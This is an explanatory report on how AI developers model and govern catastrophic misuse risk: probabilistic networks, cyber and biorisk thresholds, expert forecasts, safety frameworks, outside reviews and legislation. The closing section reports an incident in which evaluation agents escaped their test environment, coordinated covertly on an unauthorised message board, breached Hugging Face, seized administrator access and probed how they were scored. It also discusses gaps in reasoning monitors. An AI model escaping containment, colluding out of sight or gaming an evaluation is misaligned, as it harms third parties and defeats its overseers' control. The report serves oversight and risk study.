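Multiplying 0.05 by 0.5 is correct only if the sprinkler and the door fail independently. If the sprinkler fails only in power cuts, and the door needs the same power to close, then the door is always open when the sprinkler fails. The chance that both fail is then 5% instead of 2.5%, and the expected damage doubles to $20,000. If a caretaker always shuts the door when the sprinkler is broken, the expected damage is zero, even though the sprinkler fails just as often.

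The error can be much larger in a long chain. Suppose attackers have, on average, a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps. Multiplying these chances gives an overall success rate of 0.8%. But if half the attackers are experts who succeed 90% of the time at every step, and half are beginners who succeed 10% of the time, the average at each step is still 50%, yet about 24% of attempts succeed at all seven. Analysts can avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of success at each step only for attempts that got through the previous ones.

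### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram for tracking such connections. The analyst draws a node for each thing that can vary, and an arrow from each node to those it directly influences. The analyst then gives each node with no incoming arrows a simple probability, and every other node a table listing its probability for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

The diagram for the fire needs three nodes (power, sprinkler and door), with arrows from the power to the other two. Suppose the power is out during 4% of fires. When it is out, the sprinkler always fails and the door is always open. When it is on, the sprinkler fails 1% of the time and the door is open 48% of the time. The overall failure rates are still about 5% and 50%, but the chance that both fail is (0.04 × 1 × 1) + (0.96 × 0.01 × 0.48), or about 4.5%. Expected damage is about $18,000 a year.

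The analyst can also reason backwards. If a resident reports during a fire that the sprinkler has failed, the chance that the power is out rises from 4% to about 81% (0.04 ÷ 0.0496), and the chance that the door is open rises from 50% to about 90%. No arrow joins the sprinkler to the door, and the report changes the estimate for the door only because it changes the estimate for the power.

All of this depends on someone having thought of the power cut. An analyst who left it out would get 2.5%, and nothing in the diagram would show that this was too low.

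### A proposal for cyber thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, proposed using these networks to judge when a model's cyber risk becomes intolerable. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, had several complaints about the companies' existing thresholds:

- They are yes-or-no cut-offs, although risk rises by degrees.
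- They rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant".
- They concentrate on new and spectacular attacks, and may miss gradual changes in common ones.
- They often don't make clear whether the company is judging the model alone or the model in the hands of a novice or an expert.
- Most compare a new model with earlier AI, which allows risk creep.

Google's AI-free baseline partly addresses the last complaint, but the others mostly still apply. Jackson and colleagues did find a few numbers, though none is a probability of harm. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta referred to flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 framework proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, which the company later dropped.

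To build a network, analysts would start with a threshold written in words and split it until they reach things that can be measured. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold about AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope. They narrow it to social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), then to phishing, which uses deceptive messages. The nodes include how well the model writes, how believable the message is, who the attacker is, and how often filters catch such messages. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

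The probabilities would come from model tests, incident records, threat intelligence and expert opinion. Analysts can combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as a small set of observations, and a more confident expert's as a larger set. Suppose an expert thinks 20% of certain messages get through, and the analyst counts this as two successes in ten attempts. A trial then finds five successes in 90 attempts. The combined estimate is seven in 100, or 7%, which is much closer to the trial's 5.6% than to the expert's 20%.

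The phishing evidence shows why a network could be more informative than a capability threshold. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional ones. In the same study, a model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If both rates held in ordinary use, which is doubtful, about 1.5% of the automated messages would succeed against an organisation with that filter and 54% against one without it. This difference, which a threshold for persuasive writing would not capture, is much larger than the difference between the human and automated attackers.

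But the phishing network is only an illustration. Jackson and colleagues concede that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and without one the nodes that describe the model are mostly guesswork. They also say validation is difficult because there are no datasets for intolerable risk. They suggest checking whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted later incidents.

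### SaferAI's nine models

SaferAI, a research organisation that also scores companies' safety frameworks, has tried to turn test results into estimates of harm. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing messages to elite state hackers stealing secrets. Two pairs differ only in the size of the target (a small or large company, and a small or large infrastructure facility), to see whether AI helps attackers attack bigger targets. All nine models measure harm in dollars.

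For each scenario, the team first estimated the four factors assuming AI gave attackers no significant help, and had a cybersecurity expert review the values. They divided the chance of success into as many as 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For each step, they used the chance of success given success at the one before, which accounts for some of the dependence between the steps of an attack. They still treated the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage as independent of the chance of success.

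#### From test scores to dollars

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five from each. They then asked experts to imagine attackers with a model that could do every task up to a given difficulty, and to estimate how many attackers there would be and how often each step would work. These estimates link a benchmark score to each factor in the formula.

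This demands a lot of the experts. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence for every one. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. They gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop run by people with strong forecasting records, then estimated again. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own account of the project, puts the cost of this scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.

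For the other eight, the team asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for estimates under each of five expert personas. One human specialist then looked for implausible answers.

#### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected annual damage compared with no AI, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. A model that could solve everything in both benchmarks would raise the damage further. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, which is a reason to doubt any threshold based on only one factor.

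In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI apparently reduced the damage. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues traced part of the drop to how the simulated experts handled uncertainty. They calculated the average of an uncertain quantity as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. If the best guess is 10 and the range is 5 to 100, the average is about 24. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to 5 to 20, the average falls by more than half, to about 11.

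The team could directly compare human and simulated experts only on ransomware against small companies. On the chance of success at each step, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities such as the number of attackers, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts. The other eight results may therefore be too low.

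The human estimates also had problems. One expert apparently ignored the no-AI baseline and gave a value a third as large. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. The experts' combined estimates were also so skewed that the average lay above the middle half of the distribution. A few very high values largely determined the expected harm, so the average alone is a poor guide to most of the estimates.

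The simulated experts agreed with each other more closely than the humans did, but that isn't a good reason to trust them more. Five personas played by one model are probably closer to one opinion than to five. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different question. The middle 90% of AI models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. The newer models agreed even more closely.

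In the scenario that humans estimated, the main obstacles for attackers changed as AI improved. Without AI, attackers were more likely to fail at gaining higher privileges than at moving through the victim's network. With the AI of late 2025, they were more likely to fail at moving through the network. This result would be useful even if the dollar figures were badly wrong. Developers who choose their tests based on which steps stop attackers today may need to reassess those steps for each generation of models. The estimates for "current" AI are more than a year old, and today's models are probably closer to the team's hypothetical model that solves both benchmarks.

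SaferAI has not checked its models against real incidents and warns against using the figures directly for decisions. In the models, SaferAI also assumes that attackers can bypass any safeguards and that defenders don't respond.

### Why not just ask for the answer?

A critic commenting on SaferAI's account asked why experts should estimate dozens of small quantities when they could look at a model and estimate the annual damage directly. He thought the direct question would get better answers because experts would allow for effects that the formula leaves out. For example, more criminals will attempt an attack if it becomes very profitable, and victims will improve their defences if they lose enough money.

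These effects can be large. If AI doubles the chance of success, the formula gives twice the expected harm. But if the better odds also attract twice as many attackers, the expected harm rises fourfold. If defenders respond by closing off the easiest targets, it might barely rise.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and easier to agree on. The critic persuasively answered that if experts agree on every small question but disagree about the total, their agreement just hides their uncertainty inside a formula the organisers chose. SaferAI's best argument was that two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and nobody can tell without breaking the question down. Older research also suggests that breaking a question down improves estimates, though SaferAI acknowledges that this may not carry over to its kind of model. It would like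 to use both approaches and check one against the other, which seems better than relying on either alone.

### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, did ask for the total. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done well in forecasting tournaments. They asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change under various assumptions about AI and safeguards. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

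| Assumption | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete an advanced virology task | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards on models and mandatory screening by gene-synthesis companies | 0.4% |

Even at the minimum of 100,000 deaths, raising the annual probability from 0.3% to 1.5% adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. The last row is encouraging, but the safeguards it assumes include keeping the weights of frontier models private, and many developers publish their weights.

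The estimates also don't isolate the effect of AI on attackers. An expert who learns that AI has passed a hard virology test will probably infer that it has improved in many other ways, and may raise the estimate partly for that reason.

Most participants expected AI to reach the level in the second row only after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied that the risk was five times their own baseline.

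A later survey doesn't support that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, starting after o3's result. The median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks with fewer deaths but at least $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people may react less to a capability when it arrives than they predicted they would.

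The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the probability at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap. If a government had set a limit of 0.5% a year, the first group would have put the risk at least 100 times below the limit, and the second would have put it at least twice as high as the limit.

Parry and colleagues could also test some of the forecasts, which is rare in this field. They asked the forecasters to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices before those results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with both the internet and AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists' median predictions (30% and 40%) were further off than the superforecasters' (8% and 16%), but the groups were small and the difference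 could be due to chance.

So experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A developer can't correct both errors by making every estimate more cautious. The virologists' result is also a problem for companies that rely on specialists to say which steps stop a beginner, because a specialist may know the work extremely well and still misjudge how a novice would do.

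Of the 65 people who took part again, 26 lowered their estimates of outbreak risk after learning the results, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The range of answers narrowed considerably, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign that the evidence built consensus. But participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group.

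The forecasters also said that their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They expected 11% of novices to succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2030.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, sets the amount or chance of harm that is too much. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, points out that companies' policies use capabilities as a stand-in for risk.

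In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. The company would use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. The paper favors risk thresholds in principle, because harm is what people want to prevent, but argues that risk estimates are still too unreliable to base release decisions on.

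The owner of the building with 20 flats could do the same. Expected fire damage is $10,000 a year. Suppose the owner will accept $15,000. A new appliance is then acceptable if it raises the number of fires by no more than half. This limit is a capability threshold, and a laboratory can test an appliance against it without knowing anything about the building.

But if the sprinkler really fails one time in ten, expected damage is $20,000 before anyone buys a new appliance, which already exceeds the owner's limit. No test of the appliance would reveal this, so someone has to keep checking the estimates that connect the two thresholds, especially the baseline.

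Someone also has to choose the limit. In nuclear power, US regulators set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. AI has no agreed equivalent. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says it is unclear how large an increase in cybercrime should trigger action, and gives 10% as one possibility. Better statistics can't settle where to set the limit, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal question. They note that the people who would suffer from AI-enabled attacks have little control over the companies and governments that make the decisions.

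Pistillo's solution relies less on estimates of harm. He wants standards bodies to agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Companies could then measure the same skills in the same way, which would make their tests easier to compare. But a company would still need some idea of how much harm could result to decide what level of skill is too high.

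### How much weight can the numbers bear?

The best argument for using numbers is that they let people find exactly where they disagree. Anthropic and thezvi disagree about whether the company's overall risk is "low" or "medium", and without numbers they can't settle it this way. With SaferAI's models, a critic can pick out a particular assumption, such as fixed defences, and work out how the result would change without it. Forecasters can also find that their published estimates were wrong and revise them, as they did after the laboratory trial.

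The first argument against assigning probabilities is that the data are poor. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks, so even the figures for attacks without AI are uncertain. Multiplying several uncertain figures gives a very uncertain result, but people may repeat that result without its range. They did this with the 1975 reactor study and could easily do it with "0.3%". Attackers also adapt, which is hard to account for in a model based on last year's success rates.

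These objections are much stronger against absolute limits than against comparisons. If a safeguard halves the chance that an attack succeeds, it halves the expected harm whether there are 100 attackers or 10,000, as long as they don't change their behaviour in response. An analyst can therefore have decent reason to prefer one safeguard to another without knowing the total risk. To say that the total is below a fixed limit, the analyst must get every factor roughly right, and the forecasts for biological risk are far too imprecise for that.

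Developers still mostly use capability thresholds written in words. None of the main thresholds published by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta sets a maximum probability of harm. Google refers to "additional expected harm", which the formula calculates, but gives no figure for it. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI defines a catastrophic event as one causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This definition sets the size of the harm but no limit on its probability.

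Few published risk models would let the companies do much better. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, another GovAI report, says that few models explain how AI's cyber abilities might lead to harm, and develops one for a single type of attack. But a ranking of which steps matter most is often enough for companies to choose tests and safeguards.

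## Who checks the analysis, and how much of it is public?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives approve the analysis, and the public usually gets a shortened version. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to publish some of their reasoning. Since October 2025, a few outside reviewers have read private versions, but outsiders still have little say over which routes a company considers.

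### Approval inside the companies

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company approves its threat models. The group also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can ask for more testing. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

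OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without them. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". This makes one person clearly accountable. But a member who thinks a threat model is too narrow has to make the case for more tests, and possibly a delay, to the people who decide on reappointments.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody disputes that separate senior staff are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. They all report to the head of safety. Specialists may well do better work within their own fields, but someone has to look for routes to harm that cross fields, such as a model using its hacking skills to escape monitoring.

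The framework that the approvers apply has also lagged behind the models. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. Twelve days later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the next version of the framework was still in preparation.

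At Anthropic, staff draft each risk report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. After that, the report and the internal criticism normally go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors.

At least 200 employees also get the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. With that many readers, someone would probably notice if the company published a misleading summary. Employees are less likely to notice a missing pathway, because people who work on the same models every day may share blind spots.

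### What a risk report has to contain

Anthropic's policy requires each report to document:

- how the company chose which threat models to assess
- what those threat models are
- the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains, for each threat model and overall

Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and describe any notable cases where its safeguards differed from the previous report's description. The August 2026 report disclosed a lapse in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, as The Next Web reported.

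The company may redact material to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, or for other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief justification, which may be very general.

Each report may be up to 30 days out of date when it is published. thezvi writes that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

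### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version is "significantly redacted". A version counts as significantly redacted if the redactions leave readers unable to judge whether they agree with the conclusions.

Under this rule, Anthropic could redact nearly all of its analysis of novel biological weapons, and no outsider would have to check it unless a model in the report had also crossed the research threshold. Models may well gain the weapons and research abilities together, but this isn't guaranteed.

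Anthropic also decides whether its models have crossed that threshold, which includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In August it told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely, yet a company may have to call in a reviewer if its estimate is just above two but not if it is just below.

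The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of any report. It had not requested one for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should at least request one for the next.

Reviewers who carry out compulsory reviews can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They also assess the redactions, including whether the public version omits anything relevant to their disagreements with the company. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

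### The reviews published so far

Anthropic has opened its reports to outside review without waiting for a model to cross the research threshold. METR has done most of the published reviews. METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, got further evidence by asking questions, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's reviewers of the Claude Opus 4.6 report thought it represented its evidence clearly for the most part (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

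According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), reviewers of the automated research section of the February 2026 report saw five passages that the public couldn't see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its original and updated reviews with an account of the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines (METR, 2026). This is a useful precedent because readers can see how the argument changed after someone challenged it.

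Companies have kept varying amounts of control over what METR can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Readers who see only approved reviews still can't be sure that a harsher one would have been published.

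Anthropic has since widened METR's access. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's two November publications, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended on it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The reviewers could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

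This is much better than an unexplained gap, but readers still have to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure about it. Another team with the same access could reasonably have reached a different conclusion, so having one organisation do so much of the reviewing is a weakness.

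Reviews can also arrive late. METR published its assessment of the August report's research section on 5 November, almost four months after the 15 July date for the models it covered.

The pool of reviewers is growing. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, who will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Comparisons between companies are rarer, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

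### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act creates duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, whose safety and security chapter comes close to requiring pathway analysis. For each systemic risk, a signatory must write scenarios of how it could come about, then model the risk using methods that are at least state of the art. The developer decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they need to be.

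According to the text quoted by METR, signatories must also define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must cover four risks whatever their own priorities: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

That list has visibly affected OpenAI. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which it considers exploratory and better suited to monitoring after release. The document is a public summary of the company's EU framework, so regulators may have received more detail.

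The legal definition of harm has had less effect on OpenAI's thresholds. In the governance framework, OpenAI counts a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as a systemic risk, a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of casualties. But the governance framework's top tiers for cyber and for biological and chemical threats are almost word for word the Critical thresholds from 2025. A smaller attack often takes less skill, so a much lower bar for harm might be expected to lower the capability thresholds too. There may be a good reason it didn't, for example if anyone able to kill 50 people by a given route could also kill thousands, but OpenAI doesn't give one.

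California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but developers choose the thresholds themselves, and the law doesn't specify which routes to analyse. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will", because a weaker commitment is harder to violate.

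Under SB 53, developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Investigators could therefore check later whether a redaction was justified, even if the public can't.

The EU code generally calls for independent evaluators to test the most capable models, but neither the code nor SB 53 requires an outsider to approve the list of pathways. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts' views on its risk assessments. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

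### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

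| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk identification had the lowest median score. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, even though their thresholds and tests depend on a reasonably complete list of routes to harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

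Independent checks inside the companies were weak too. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. METR had found some accountability provision in all twelve policies, so the problem is mostly that the provisions were limited or vague.

The researchers graded what companies promised in the documents, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent private threat models but a short public framework would score badly, and one that promised a lot and did little could score well. The grades also depended more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was, and they involved subjective judgement. They predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and the governance framework that OpenAI published in May.

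The researchers acknowledge that the low scores may partly reflect how young the field is. That explanation is more convincing for risk modelling, where the methods are still immature, than for audit, which companies in other industries have practised for decades.

### Publishing a route without helping an attacker

Publishing a detailed route can help defenders see which step to guard, but it can also help attackers see which step to solve. Keeping the description vague avoids helping attackers, but then defenders can't use it either, and critics can't find its mistakes.

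Meta publishes brief descriptions of its scenarios but withholds the full steps. Critics can therefore spot a missing scenario or question the choice of attacker, but they will find it much harder to check whether Meta has identified the right bottleneck. This is a serious limitation because specialists badly misjudged what novices could do in the 2025 laboratory trial.

Governments can examine some details that companies can't publish or can't study. OpenAI says it can't fully research nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting because much of the necessary expertise is secret. It plans to consult US national security officials. Anthropic plans to share its work on the most worrying routes involving novel weapons with policymakers. Officials may be able to correct mistakes in this work, but the public will have trouble finding out whether they did.

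Confidential review lets outsiders publish conclusions about evidence that stays secret. It might be most valuable for chemical and biological routes, whose details are probably the most dangerous to release, but companies have used it least there so far. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's reports cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research. SecureBio could help fill the gap if it publishes its conclusions.

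Companies also keep secrets from each other. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's acceleration assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's analysis is that faster progress elsewhere could bring every other threat forward, so it has a legitimate safety reason to withhold this information. But any company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Anthropic's policy already treats public safety and intellectual property as separate grounds for redaction, so the company could label each redacted passage with the ground that applies.

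## What have real incidents shown about the analyses?

An incident lets outsiders compare a company's analysis with an event the company didn't plan. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test meant to measure how dangerous OpenAI's models were.

### A test that caused harm

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents have to break into practice software. Some agents got out of the test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained limited private data. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some involvement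 from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

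Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by accident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI says attempts to cheat by looking up solutions were a primary driver of the attack. METR found that the agents could already work out the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because they expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise the agents' scores. The difference matters for prevention because better protection for answer keys would do little to stop agents that can already work out the answers.

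### What the analysis had missed

OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and in July it had not yet placed any model at that level. The requirement therefore didn't apply to the models in the Hugging Face incident. Limiting the requirement to Critical models makes sense if harm comes mostly from people using a released model, but in this incident it came from the test itself.

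Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities remove some safeguards to see everything a model can do. They have to choose how to contain the model before they know what it can do, so the containment is only as good as their guess. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the controls reflected the company's "understanding of the threat at the time".

That understanding was out of date. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said that model capabilities "have grown faster than we expected" and that there were things the company could improve internally. Many security experts put more weight on the second cause and have argued that basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Both explanations fit the Hugging Face case, in which the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI's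 staff also had several chances to stop them.

The assumption that agents would work separately may have been the most important mistake. Suppose an attack has seven steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of solving each one. A single agent will complete the attack about once in ten million attempts. If 100 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about one in 100,000. But if they share every solution, only one agent needs to solve each step, and the group will complete the attack more than 99.9% of the time. Real agents make similar mistakes to one another, so they would do worse, but a test of one agent could still badly underestimate what many can do together. METR reports that the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments.

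Rare behaviour also matters more when there are many agents. If one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board, a developer could run hundreds of tests without seeing it, yet a run of 20,000 agents would have about an 86% chance of including at least one that would. Other agents could then join without having to think of the idea themselves. Some agents that found the board refused to take part, and a few objected to particular tactics, so a measure of how well the model behaved on average would have been a poor guide to what the group did.

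OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations need continuous human direction, proceed in sequence or are limited by human attention. This is a problem for analyses that divide an attack into successive stages and estimate how many days of expert work each would take. An attack may still have these stages, but many agents can work on them at once and pass on what they find.

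OpenAI had identified abilities that mattered in the incident. Its April 2025 list of Research Categories included long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, but OpenAI had not set a threshold for either or turned them into a rule that would have protected outsiders during a test.

### Four warnings

OpenAI's monitors for written reasoning didn't cover these evaluations. The company had concentrated those monitors on the work it considered riskiest, which was training runs for its most advanced models and internal use. Staff and other security tools did detect parts of the problem, according to OpenAI's technical report.

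| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
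| 5 July | Responders to an outage found that agents had taken over an internal service | Staff took the service offline and added protections, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in the research environment | Staff stopped the evaluation and, the next day, connected it to the Hugging Face breach |

Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

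OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the responders on 27 June correctly identified the source of the activity and let the evaluation continue. They misjudged what the activity could lead to, which pathway analysis is supposed to identify.

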